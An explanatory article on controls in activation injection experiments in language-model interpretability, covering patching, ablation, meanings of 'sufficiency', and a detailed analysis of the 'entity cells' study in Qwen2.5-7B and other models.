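# Controls for activation injection experiments: mean initialisation, wrong-unit substitution and tests of sufficiency

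## What an injection experiment is and what "sufficient" can mean

In an activation injection experiment, the experimenter runs a trained neural network on some input, sets one internal component to a chosen value during the run, and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a model's behaviour by its internal computations. A typical hypothesis is that a certain component represents a certain concept, such as a city or a person. If so, activating the component should make the model behave as though the text had mentioned that city or person. Researchers tend to conclude from such experiments, including the 2026 work on "entity cells" in a language model, that the component is *sufficient* for the behaviour. They use that word in at least three senses, and a component can be sufficient in one sense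 but not in another.

### Layers, the residual stream and neurons

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token position a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a layer in two steps, leaving aside some rescaling:

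h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

In the attention step, several "heads" work in parallel to move information between token positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) step processes each position separately. Both steps only add their outputs to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the initial vector plus the outputs of all earlier components. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, therefore treats the stream as a shared channel that each component reads from and writes to.

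An MLP consists of thousands of neurons, each with a detector and an output vector v. The detector is a vector w with an offset b. The network compares w with the stream and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function σ to get the neuron's activation, a = σ(w·h′ + b). The neuron then adds a·v to the stream. Since w, b and v are fixed after training, only a varies with the input. Many recent models use gated MLPs, which compute a from two detectors but use the output vector in the same way. Here, a *unit* is one component that an experimenter can set separately, usually a single neuron. Calling a unit "the Paris neuron" is a hypothesis, since individual neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

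### Three ways to intervene

The simplest intervention changes a unit's activation from a to a chosen number c, which changes the stream by (c − a)·v. The same setting therefore causes a large change if the unit was inactive and none if its activation was already c. A second method adds a vector to the stream, replacing h with h + αv, so the size of the change depends only on the injection scale α and the length of v. The third method, activation patching, saves some activations from a run on one input and writes them over the corresponding activations in a run on another input. The model produces the copied values itself, but in ordinary use they may never occur alongside the other activations in the second run.

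All three can be used for either injection or ablation. *Injection* adds something the input did not supply, while *ablation* removes something to see what the model loses. The removed value has to be replaced with another. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists the usual replacements: zero, an average over many inputs, the value from a contrasting input, or a constant chosen to keep the model's error low. Another method adds random noise to the input vectors. Nothing in training makes zero a neutral value, and a component that is normally around 5 is in an unusual state at 0.

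### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Suppose a model completes the clean prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and the corrupted prompt "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test sufficiency. The rest of that run has no information about the Colosseum, so if the model now answers "Rome", the copied activations were enough to restore that answer. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to test necessity. The rest of that run still has information about the Colosseum, so if "Rome" disappears, the other components could not make up for the loss.

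The two tests can give different results for the same component, as a pair of logic gates shows. If a component C fires when A *or* B does, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, so A is sufficient, but breaking A alone changes nothing because B still makes C fire. If C fires only when A *and* B both do, breaking A destroys the behaviour, but restoring A alone doesn't bring it back because B is still corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda point to both arrangements in real transformers. An "and" can arise when a later attention head depends on an earlier one, and an "or" can arise from backup heads, which take over when an experimenter disables the head that normally does the job.

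*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) shows how wide the gap can get. It examines a classifier that uses 9,216 neurons from the language model BERT to distinguish human-written from machine-written text, and singles out between 53 and 92 of them. Copying values from donor texts into the selected neurons flipped verdicts of "human" 10 to 16 times as often as doing the same to random neurons. Yet replacing the selected neurons' values with their averages lowered accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points, against 0.00 to 0.06 for random neurons, because thousands of other neurons carried much the same information. Patching in the reverse direction did show that the selected neurons were partly necessary, and the study treats the averaging result as a lower bound.

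When a network stores a signal redundantly, patching one carrier of that signal can change a decision even if ablating the same carrier does not. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for an idealised model with several carriers of the same signal. The effect of patching a carrier grows with the contrast between the donor run and the receiving run, while the effect of ablating it grows with what the carrier already contributes in the receiving run. Without further assumptions, neither quantity limits the other. If each of ten carriers has enough contrast to flip a decision, patching any one of them flips it, but ablating any one may leave it unchanged.

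### Three meanings of "sufficient"

The strictest meaning of "sufficient" is isolation, where the behaviour occurs when only this part of the model is active. Barez and colleagues score this by replacing every component outside the set S with reference values and dividing the remaining performance by that of the intact model. A score near 1 means that S alone performs nearly as well as the intact model.

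A second meaning is restoration, where a part is sufficient if restoring it in a run that lacked it brings the behaviour back. The denoising test uses this meaning. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses a similar definition in a study of subject–verb agreement, where a component counts as sufficient if intervening on it has about the same effect as swapping a singular subject for a plural one. The study uses this test rather than ablating everything outside the component because, with a single component, it is hard to say what "everything outside" should include.

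The weakest meaning asks only that the output distribution shift on average. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on what causal inference demands of interpretability, state what a patching experiment establishes in these terms:

E[p(y | do(h_S := h̃_S), x)] ≠ E[p(y | x)]

Here x is a prompt, y is the output, and "do" means that S is forced to the value h̃_S. The averages are over prompts. The inequality holds for any change, even a tiny one or one in the wrong direction, so we must add the predicted effect as a further condition.

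Joshi and colleagues mainly object to papers that show that intervening on a set of components S changes behaviour and then describe S as *the* mechanism. That description implies that S is both necessary and unique, which the experiment does not establish. Another set might have produced the same change, and forcing S to a value does not show what the model would have done without S. Joshi and colleagues call what patching identifies a control handle. They recommend also running the noising test as a practical step towards closing the gap, but they hold that showing necessity for a particular input also requires a model of what stays fixed, and that showing uniqueness requires ruling out the alternatives.

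The literature mixes the three meanings. An appendix to the survey by Barez and colleagues defines sufficiency as isolation ("Only S is active") but then prescribes a restoration test for it. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) explains sufficiency as a component's ability to produce a behaviour on its own, but tests it by injecting features into neutral inputs while the rest of the model runs. The study measures the prediction of a separate classifier attached to the model and makes no claim about the words the model would output.

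For example, suppose unit U in a toy network responds to France, unit R responds to a request for a capital, and the network answers "Paris" only when both units are on.

| Run | R | U | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is" | 1 | 1 | Paris |
| "The capital of X is" | 1 | 0 | none |
| "The capital of X is", with U set to 1 | 1 | 1 | Paris |
| Everything except U set to 0 | 0 | 1 | none |

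U passes the restoration test in the third row. It also passes the average-shift test, because setting U to 1 raises the rate of "Paris" from zero to one half over a set of prompts about X, half of which ask for a capital. U fails when tested in isolation. It passed the restoration test because the corrupted prompt had already switched R on. If that prompt had been a string of random words, U would have failed the restoration test too.

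A single neuron in a large language model is almost certain to fail the isolation test, because a model with everything else switched off can hardly form a sentence. A more reasonable target is a *sufficient causal handle*, a unit whose injection produces the predicted behaviour under starting conditions that are stated as part of the claim. Zhao similarly defines a circuit as a small set of connected internal variables that reproduces a behaviour "under specified interventions", and warns that adding a feature's direction may bypass the computation that would normally produce it. Showing that a unit is a sufficient causal handle does not establish whether the model needs the unit, whether other units would work equally well, or whether the unit stores the knowledge that comes out.

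### The strict test on a protein model

Isolation is feasible in a small network with a simple task. In *Retrieval and competition*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied ESM2-8M, a six-layer transformer trained on protein sequences. Most proteins begin with the amino acid methionine, and when they masked the first position, the model predicted methionine in 57 of 63 test sequences. Two attention heads, one in layer 1 and one in layer 6, appeared to account for this. When ablation was confined to the masked position, the two heads together produced methionine every time.

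Then the experimenters zeroed everything, at every position, except the attention modules of those two layers, and the rate fell to 0%. The heads had relied on a special token that marks the beginning of the sequence, and the milder test had left the processing of that token intact. Keeping the MLPs of layers 1, 2 and 4 at that token, together with the two attention modules at the masked position, brought the rate back to 80.4%. In a related test on the paper's minimal circuit, keeping MLPs only at the beginning token gave 0%, and keeping them at both that token and the masked one gave 100%. Which components counted as "sufficient" therefore depended on what else the experimenters left running.

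The isolated circuit also predicted methionine at 41% of internal positions, where the full model never did, because the rest of the network normally outweighs the circuit there. Competition from the rest of the network works against injection too. Jedryszek and Crook copied the layer-6 head's activations into six chains of one repeated amino acid, where the model does not predict methionine, and the prediction did not return in any of them. Zeroing so much of a network also makes failures hard to interpret, because zero is an arbitrary value. If an isolated circuit fails, it may be incomplete, or it may be unable to function when the components around it are set to zero.

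### What a control run does

An injection adds a vector of a certain size, from a certain unit, at a certain layer and position, and any of these might explain a successful result. A control run keeps everything the same except the one feature under test. If the hypothesis is that the unit stands for France, a suitable control injects another unit at the same place and strength, on the same prompt. If the model still outputs "Paris", the identity of the unit was not the cause.

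The choice of prompts follows the same logic. Changing "Colosseum" to "Louvre" varies the landmark but keeps the language and type of question fixed, while translating the sentence into Italian varies the language but keeps the landmark fixed. Heimersheim and Nanda add that the comparison cannot detect components that the change does not affect. Patching between prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden finds the components that distinguish the two people, but misses those that determine that the answer should be a country. Each control therefore rules out one explanation but not others. Barez and colleagues ask for a comparison with random components of matched size, and Zhao asks for runs that patch unrelated states.

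These do not rule out every explanation, so Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want papers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims. For activation patching they name three: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, the patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and the output measure captures the property of interest. They want authors to number such assumptions, test at least one or say what finding would count against it, and explain how the conclusion changes if it fails. Lin and Liu report that none of 30 papers had a section devoted to this, but that is weaker evidence than it seems because the coders worked from abstracts and basic details, which would be unlikely to reveal such a section. A smaller audit searched the main text of ten papers, which Lin and Liu had picked by hand, and also found none. Their recommendation does not depend on these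 counts, because an effect on the output is evidence for a particular mechanism only if other ways of producing that effect have been ruled out.

A rival explanation for a correct answer involves the state in which the injection begins. *Movement* means that the unit shifts an existing representation of the right general kind towards a particular concept. *Reconstruction* means that the unit produces the concept's representation when no suitable representation is already in place. Either can lead to the same correct answer, and evidence of movement is not evidence of reconstruction.

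## Entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B: the experiment and its results

When a language model reads "Barack Obama", it has to connect the name with the facts about Obama that it learned in training. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, asked whether a model does this gradually over many layers or through a few localised access points. They hypothesised that a single MLP neuron, which they call an entity cell, gives access to what the model knows about a person or place. The term alludes to the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person, such as your grandmother. The entity cells they found were usually in early layers.

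Yona and colleagues first searched the model for a neuron that responds consistently to each entity. They then suppressed the neuron to see whether the model lost its knowledge of that entity. Finally, they activated the neuron in a prompt that did not name the entity, to see whether this restored the knowledge.

Yona and colleagues did most of this work on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. A base model has been trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions. This one has 28 layers with gated MLPs, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). Each MLP has 18,944 neurons, according to a comparison of model sizes in *Reviser* (2026), a paper on text editing, so the search covers about 530,000 neurons. They label each neuron by layer and number, counting layers from 0, so L2-N10941 is neuron 10,941 in layer 2.

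### Finding a neuron for each entity

The entities come from PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions introduced in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022). Mallen and colleagues generated the questions from the Wikidata database, using 16 kinds of fact, such as a person's occupation, a film's director or a country's capital. They found that models generally answer more accurately when the subject's Wikipedia page gets more visits. Popular entities are therefore a sensible choice for studying recall, since researchers can only study how a model retrieves a fact if the model has stored it.

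Yona and colleagues started with countries, cities and famous people, then added the most popular remaining subjects that had at least two questions. Their final set has 200 entities: 82 places, 48 people, 6 organisations and 64 others, many of them films.

For each entity, Yona and colleagues gave the model short fragments such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. Since the name stays the same while the attribute changes, a neuron that responds to the entity should be active in all the fragments. Earlier research on "knowledge neurons" had instead rephrased a single fact to find the neurons tied to it. The list of templates contains 100 attributes, but Yona and colleagues report using two prompts per entity.

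Raw activations are hard to compare, because one neuron may normally vary between −0.1 and 0.1 and another between −5 and 5. To put them on a common scale, Yona and colleagues ran the model on 399 generic prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in". They calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each neuron's activation at the last token of these prompts. For an activation a on an entity prompt, the normalised value is

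z = (a − μ) / (σ + ε)

where ε is 0.000001 and prevents division by zero. A z of 8 means that the activation is eight standard deviations above the neuron's usual level. The stability score then combines the z values from all the prompts about one entity:

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z + ε)

For example, suppose neuron A has z values of 6 and 8 on two prompts, and neuron B has values of 4 and 12. B has the higher mean, 8 against 7, but also the higher standard deviation, 4 against 1, so A scores 49 and B scores 16. The neuron with the highest score in the network becomes the candidate cell for that entity. Because the formula squares the mean, a neuron whose activation drops far below its usual level can also score highest. The score does not compare one entity with another, so a neuron that responded strongly to every name could in principle score highest for all of them.

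In Qwen2.5-7B, nearly every entity had its own winning neuron. For 198 of the 200 entities, this neuron was in layers 0 to 5, which contain only about a fifth of the network's neurons. The two exceptions were "Power" in layer 22 and "Saw" in layer 27.

Yona and colleagues point out that the architecture does not force this pattern, but the score may contribute to it. The prompts about an entity differ only in the words before the name, and in the first few layers the vector at the name has had little chance to take in information from those words. Activations in those layers will therefore tend to vary less between prompts, which raises the score.

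The search results were also fairly consistent across different ways of writing a name. Most spellings and phrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, L2-N10941. The abbreviation "FBI" and the bureau's full name shared L2-N11955, and "Paris" in different languages led to L1-N231. Yona and colleagues take this as a sign that the cells respond to an entity's identity rather than to a particular sequence of tokens.

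A few entries in the list of cells fit that interpretation less well. Troy and Helen of Troy have the same top neuron, as do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the search reads activations at the end of the name. Helen of Troy is a person and Troy is a city, so here the neuron seems to respond to the last word.

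### Suppressing the neuron

A neuron can respond reliably to Obama without influencing what the model recalls about him. To test for influence, Yona and colleagues multiplied the neuron's activation at every token position by a factor, which they lowered from 1 to −3 in 20 steps. A factor of 1 leaves the model unchanged, 0 removes the neuron's contribution, and negative factors reverse it. For example, a neuron with a normal activation of 5 and an output vector v adds 5v to the residual stream, but at a factor of −3 it adds −15v. That change is four times as large as the change from switching the neuron off.

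Yona and colleagues measured recall by the log-probability of correct answers. They scaled this measure so that the intact model scores 1.0, using the average result for unfamiliar names put in the entity's place as a reference point. In their main example, they suppressed the Obama neuron and tested the model on both Obama and Donald Trump. At a factor of −3, the score for Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump was 0.996. The model also continued the prompt fluently, so the loss was not a general breakdown.

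They then applied the same kind of test to all 200 candidates. They marked a cell as "trustworthy" if suppressing it caused a substantial loss for its own entity without destabilising the model. The automated checks also included whether the cell was in an early layer. Of the candidates, 131 passed: 56 of 82 for places, 26 of 48 for people, 4 of 6 for organisations and 45 of 64 for the rest. The candidates for Berlin, Italy, California and George Washington all failed, even though these entities are famous.

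Only the 131 trustworthy cells went on to the injection test, and Yona and colleagues describe how they chose them in two different ways. Their methods section describes a filter that compares injection runs, which would have favoured cells already known to work. Their results section and appendix describe a filter based on ablation. The second description fits the numbers better, because at most 75 of the 131 later met the criterion for successful injection, so that criterion cannot have been used to select them.

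### Injecting the neuron, step by step

Yona and colleagues illustrate the injection with the question "Who is the spouse of X?", where X replaces the name Barack Obama. None of the 16 question types in PopQA asks about a spouse, but the procedure is the same for the questions they scored.

1. Write the original question, "Who is the spouse of Barack Obama?", after the word "Question:" and put the word "Answer:" on the next line.
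2. Make a second version of the prompt in which X replaces the first occurrence of the name, and note the position of the X token.
3. List the accepted answers and take the first token of each. Here the list would include the first token of "Michelle".
4. Run the model on the version with the name. Record the highest probability that it assigns to any of the listed tokens as the next token, p_full. This is the concept-present run.
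5. Run the model on the version with X, without intervening, and record the same quantity as p_0.
6. Run the version with X again. At the X token, in the layer that contains the Obama neuron, set all the MLP activations to their averages over many entities.
7. In the same run, change the Obama neuron from its average m to m + α(v − m), where v is a value estimated from prompts that do name Obama.
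8. Let the remaining layers run as usual and record the resulting probability, p_1.
9. Divide p_1 by p_full.

Step 6, the mean initialisation, replaces all 18,944 neuron activations inside the chosen layer's MLP at X with their mean values. Yona and colleagues call what is replaced the "full hidden vector", which could also mean the residual stream, but their algorithm indexes it by neuron, so it must be the MLP activations. The residual stream at X still contains whatever the earlier layers put there. With this replacement, the MLP adds to that stream what it would add for an average entity, and step 7 then introduces something specific to Obama.

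The injection scale α controls how far step 7 moves the neuron from its average activation. If the Obama neuron has an average activation of 0.2 across entities and a value of 3.2 when the prompt names Obama, then α = 1 sets it to 3.2, its ordinary value for Obama. With α = 8 the neuron is set to 24.2, and with α = 200 it is set to 600.2.

Yona and colleagues tried nine values for each entity (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 200) and used the one that worked best. They acknowledge that this may give more optimistic results than a single fixed value would.

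They compared the injection with two control runs. The first uses mean initialisation without step 7, which shows what the model answers about an average entity. The second is the wrong-unit control, which they call wrong-cell injection. It performs step 7 with a neuron that the search had assigned to a different entity.

### How often the answer came back

Yona and colleagues counted a question as correct if the first token of any correct answer was among the model's five most probable next tokens, a measure they call pass@5. In the original scoring of PopQA, Mallen and colleagues instead let the model write an answer and looked for a correct name within it. If the answer is "New Delhi", pass@5 counts the question as correct when "New" is the fifth most likely token, even if the model would have written something else.

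The 131 trustworthy entities had two questions each, for a total of 262. The model passed 109 of them, or 41.6%, in the concept-present run. Yona and colleagues report the injection results for these 109 only. If the model cannot answer a question when the prompt names the entity, we can learn little about the neuron from its failure to answer after an injection.

| Run on the prompt with X | Questions passed, out of 109 |
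|---|---|
| Mean initialisation alone | 1.8% |
| Mean initialisation and the correct cell | 63.3% |
| Mean initialisation and a wrong cell | 1.8% |

These percentages correspond to 2, 69 and 2 of the 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name. Setting one neuron to a suitable value therefore restored 69 answers, while an average entity or another entity's neuron almost never produced the right answer. In the reported setting, none of the nine injection scales restored the other 40 answers.

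Yona and colleagues also counted successes by entity, using the ratio from step 9, which they call RelProb. They average the probabilities over an entity's questions before dividing. An entity passes if its RelProb after injection is at least 0.30 and is at least 0.05 higher than both the RelProb without injection and the RelProb with a wrong cell. For example, suppose the correct token has an average probability of 0.40 when the prompt names the entity, 0.14 after injection, 0.01 without injection and 0.02 with the wrong cell. The last three give RelProbs of 0.35, 0.025 and 0.05, so the entity passes, although another token may still be more probable than the correct one.

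The 109 questions cover 79 entities, and 41 of these passed when Yona and colleagues injected only the top-ranked neuron. When they injected the top five together, 42 passed, so only one entity needed more than one neuron. This is the main evidence for their claim that a single neuron is usually enough when injection works. Nearly half of the entities stayed below the threshold even with five neurons.

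In the full group of 131 entities, 74 passed with one neuron and 75 with five. By subtraction from the earlier figures, 33 of the other 52 entities also passed with one neuron, although the model had failed both questions about each of them even with the name in the prompt. This can happen because the criterion is a ratio. If the correct token has a probability of 0.01 in the concept-present run, a probability of 0.003 after injection reaches the threshold of 0.30, provided that the probabilities in the two control runs are low enough. The entity count therefore measures how many entities recover part of the effect of the name through injection, and an entity can pass without the model answering correctly in either run.

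Yona and colleagues suggest that the cell moves the computation towards a state that fits the entity, and that this state gives access to facts distributed elsewhere in the network. They do not conclude that the cell contains all the facts. Their suggestion would be compatible with *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026), which found that recalling a fact in two other models usually takes several non-adjacent layers.

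### The same experiment on other models

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the version of the model trained to follow instructions, has almost the same cells. The search found the same top neuron as in the base model for 190 of the 200 entities, and a top neuron in the same layer for 191. The ablation filter accepted 123 cells, against 131 in the base model, and injecting the correct cell again worked better than either control. But the two models share most of their training, so these results are better evidence that the cells are stable than that other networks develop them.

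Qwen3-8B, a later model in the same family, gave weaker results. The top neurons were again concentrated in early layers, but only 42 entities, compared with 79 in Qwen2.5-7B, had both a trustworthy cell and a question that the model answered correctly in the concept-present run. Injecting the correct cell still improved on the controls, though by a smaller and less consistent margin.

The Obama example was also less clear in Qwen3-8B. Its Obama neuron had only a weak effect when injected, and the ablation test on Obama and Trump was noisy. Yona and colleagues therefore also show a test in which they suppressed a London neuron, with Paris as the comparison. This test separated the two entities better.

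They also tested OLMo-7B, OpenLLaMA-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which are outside the Qwen family. For these models, they report results from injecting the five top-ranked neurons together, again with a search for the best α. The fairest comparison is therefore with the five-neuron result in Qwen2.5-7B, where 75 of 131 entities passed.

| Model | Passed the ablation filter, out of 200 | Of these, passed injection | Passed both, as a share of 200 |
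|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 131 | 75 (57%) | 37.5% |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 (62%) | 11.5% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 (36%) | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 (12.5%) | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 (12.5%) | 2.5% |

OLMo's success rate among trustworthy cells is slightly higher than Qwen2.5-7B's. The two models differ mainly in how many cells passed the ablation filter, which was 131 in Qwen2.5-7B and only 37 in OLMo. Even in OLMo, ablation was less selective than in Qwen2.5-7B, and suppressing the target's neuron also reduced recall of the comparison entity. In both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, 40 cells passed the ablation filter, and 35 of those failed the injection test.

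Outside the Qwen family, the top neurons were also generally spread over more layers and lay deeper in the network. They depended more on the form of the name. With spelling variants, acronyms and translations, the search returned exactly the same neuron in only 30% of cases for OLMo and OpenLLaMA, 40% for Mistral and 50% for Llama. Yona and colleagues conclude that they can often find candidate cells in other families, but that strong causal effects do not carry over reliably.

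### Limits that the authors acknowledge

All the questions come from one dataset, and the strongest evidence comes from one model. Yona and colleagues suggest that the mixture of training data may explain why the effect is clearest in Qwen2.5-7B, but they leave this for replications to test. The effects were clearest for popular entities, and the injection and ablation experiments cover only a narrow range of relations. Yona and colleagues do not claim that entity cells are the only mechanism of recall.

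The search has two acknowledged weaknesses. Because it ranks neurons one at a time, it could miss an entity that the network represents through several neurons, none of which stands out alone. The choice of neuron can also be unstable with only two prompts per entity. A neuron with z values of 1.000 and 1.001 barely departs from its usual level, but its S is about 2,000 because the two values are nearly equal. Neuron A in the earlier example, with much larger values of 6 and 8, had an S of 49. Some such coincidences are likely among half a million neurons, and more prompts would make them rarer.

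Most of the measures also use only the first token of an answer. Yona and colleagues note that this can underestimate what the model knows when the answer has several tokens. A good result can also reflect lexical priming, in which an injection makes words associated with an entity more likely without retrieving the fact. For example, if an Obama neuron simply made "Michelle" more probable in any context, the model would pass the spouse question.

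Yona and colleagues also report a single exploratory case study in which they tried to change what the model says about Obama's spouse. They optimised a vector, added at the Obama cell's layer, to make a chosen answer more likely while preserving six other facts about him. Because this vector can point in any direction, the experiment does not test what the neuron can do by itself.

Their most important qualification is that the experiment probes "directional movement on an existing entity manifold" and not the reconstruction of an entity from a single neuron. The "manifold" is the region of activation space that contains the model's representations of entities. In every successful run, mean initialisation had set the other neurons in that MLP to values typical of an entity before the injection changed the chosen neuron.

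## What mean initialisation and the wrong-cell control each exclude

The mean-only, correct-cell and wrong-cell runs all begin with mean initialisation, so that step alone cannot explain why the correct cell restored 69 answers and each control only two. For the same reason, the comparison cannot show whether the correct cell would have worked without mean initialisation.

### The difference between the runs

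Let h′ be the residual stream at the X token just before the chosen layer's MLP, and let u_i be the output vector of neuron i. (The letter v now stands for a neuron's value when the prompt names its entity.) With every neuron at its average m_i, the stream after the layer is

h_mean = h′ + Σ m_i·u_i

where the sum runs over all 18,944 neurons. The correct-cell run changes one term of this sum. Neuron j goes from m_j to m_j + α(v_j − m_j), so the stream becomes

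h_cell = h_mean + α(v_j − m_j)·u_j

The two runs are identical in all earlier layers and, at this depth, at every other token, so the rise from 1.8% to 63.3% must come from adding α(v_j − m_j) times one neuron's output vector. The experiment tests whether moving the activation from h_mean along u_j leads the later layers to the right answer. Yona and colleagues also describe this as movement.

How much the starting point contributes depends on where the averages are inserted. The pseudocode inserts them into the MLP. The neuron numbers support this, since the Obama neuron is number 10,941 and the residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B has only 3,584 entries.

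Details like this can change a result substantially. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared switching off a single attention head before and after the step that mixes the outputs of all the heads. The effects of the two methods were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their five most important heads did not overlap.

Putting the averages in one layer's MLP makes the starting point a mixture of a placeholder and an entity. If the averages replaced the whole stream, they would already supply everything that the earlier layers normally build for an entity, and the cell would need to add less. The phrase "existing entity manifold" would fit that arrangement better than the one in the pseudocode. The algebra would also change slightly, because neuron j would compute its activation from the average stream and, since neurons are nonlinear, the result need not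 equal m_j.

### An invented example of movement and reconstruction

Suppose the stream has only three numbers. The first measures how strongly the token looks like a name, the second measures how strongly it looks like a place, and the third identifies one particular city. That city's representation is (1, 1, 2). The average over entities is (1, 0.5, 0), because all have names and half are places. The right unit adds (0, 0, 2), and a wrong unit adds (0, 2, 0).

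Starting from the mean, the right unit gives (1, 0.5, 2), which is 0.5 away from the target. Starting from zero, it gives (0, 0, 2). The city's identity is there, but nothing marks the token as a name or a place, and the distance is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41. The distances for all the combinations are:

| Invented example | No unit | Right unit | Wrong unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from zero | 2.45 | 1.41 | 2.45 |
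| Starting from the mean | 2.06 | 0.50 | 2.50 |

The right unit helps whether activations start at their mean or at zero. When they start at the mean, the representation is already largely in place, and the unit only has to move it the rest of the way. The unit falls well short of reconstructing the whole representation alone from zero.

Distance does not determine how later layers respond, though. Suppose a later neuron fires whenever the third number exceeds 1.5. It fires for both (0, 0, 2) and the target, so for that neuron the right unit is enough whether we start from zero or from the mean. Another neuron might fire only when the first and third numbers add up to more than 2.5. The sum is 3 for both the target and the mean with the right unit, so the neuron fires. Starting from zero, the right unit gives a sum of only 2, so the neuron does not fire.

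Normalisation is a further complication. Qwen2.5-7B rescales the stream before each attention and MLP step, so the stream's direction matters more than its length. Doubling the injection in the example gives (1, 0.5, 4), which is 2.06 from the target, the same distance as the mean alone. But its direction is much closer to the target's. Its cosine similarity to the target is 0.93, compared with 0.55 for the mean alone, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. *do we need sparsity afterall*, a forum post on steering individual neurons, reports that the effects levelled off at high strengths and attributes this to nonlinearity and normalisation.

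At α = 200, the example gives (1, 0.5, 400). After rescaling, this is almost indistinguishable from the right unit alone, because the push is so much larger than the mean. An entity that needed a very large α might therefore be better evidence about reconstruction than one that passed at α = 1, where the starting point still makes up much of the stream. How far this applies to the real network depends on the length of u_j relative to the stream. Yona and colleagues do not list the α they chose for each entity, so we cannot separate their results by α.

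### The six possible runs

A complete design would cross two starting conditions with three choices of unit.

| | No unit | Right unit | Wrong unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No initialisation | Recorded, but no pass rate given | Not reported | Not reported |
| Mean initialisation | 1.8% | 63.3% | 1.8% |

The run with neither initialisation nor unit is the plain prompt with X, which Yona and colleagues use only in their criterion for entities.

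The mean-only run rules out lucky guesses. A model asked to name the capital of an unspecified country might rank "Paris" highly because it is a common answer, and it would then pass the question about France without any contribution from a neuron. The low score shows that the wording of the question and an average entity are rarely enough to produce the correct answer. It also shows that the averages themselves don't carry the answers. If the average covers 200 entities including the target, the target contributes 0.5% of it, which was clearly too little to produce the answer.

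The run most relevant to reconstruction would inject the right neuron without mean initialisation. It would leave the other neurons as X produces them and set neuron j to the value it has in the initialised run. A pass rate near 63% would mean that the neuron works with a bare placeholder and doesn't need the average entity. A rate near 2% would mean that it works only in combination with the averages. Even a success would not show reconstruction from the neuron alone, because "Who is the spouse of X?" already implies that X is a person. Replacing X with a token that cannot be a name would make the test harder.

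The design should also include the wrong unit without initialisation. Otherwise, if the right unit succeeds from a bare placeholder, that might only show that pushing X hard in some direction makes the model treat it as a name.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) uses a test closer to reconstruction. It keeps a group of neurons, ablates all the other MLP neurons in the same layers, and checks whether the model's predictions stay largely the same. Some small groups that span several layers pass this test, but many prompts remain unexplained.

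If the ablation value is an average, the arithmetic within a layer is the same as in the entity-cell experiment at α = 1, where one neuron has its natural value and the rest have their means. The input differs, because an ordinary prompt still contains the name and the untouched layers can use it. Yona and colleagues removed the name, which makes their test stricter in that respect, but they allowed α to go far above 1.

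### Which average, and why an average at all

Yona and colleagues call the starting point a "mean-entity" vector but do not specify which entities it averages. If it averages all 200 entities, the mix is 41% places, 24% people, 3% organisations, and 32% films and other things. The average would then look somewhat like a place, even when the question is about a person.

Averaging over only the target's category would make the test easier, so the pass rate should rise. In the invented example, the average over places would be (1, 1, 0), and the right unit would move it exactly to the target. But a pass would support only the narrower claim that the neuron picks out one city once the model already represents a city. Categories also differ in size. With only six organisations, the target itself would contribute a sixth of the average unless the experimenter left it out.

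Starting from an average over generic tokens would be a harder test. Yona and colleagues already have such an average from the 399 generic prompts behind their z values. Many of those prompts end in an ordinary word such as "in", so using their average would remove most of what marks X as an entity, and a success would be better evidence of reconstruction. Running all three versions would show how much of a representation has to be in place before the neuron works.

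Ablation experiments also require a neutral value, so research on them offers some guidance. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a component's output into a reference mean and the deviation from that mean on a particular input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. In the entity-cell experiment, mean initialisation replaces what is particular to X with what is typical of entities.

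Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value can harm a model. Deletion removes information the model needed, while spoofing inserts false information. Spoofing leads the model to process the input as if it were a different one, or puts it in a state that never arose in training. To minimise spoofing, they search for the constant that least disturbs the model's predictions. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average, because its average damage is an average of the damage done by individual constants.

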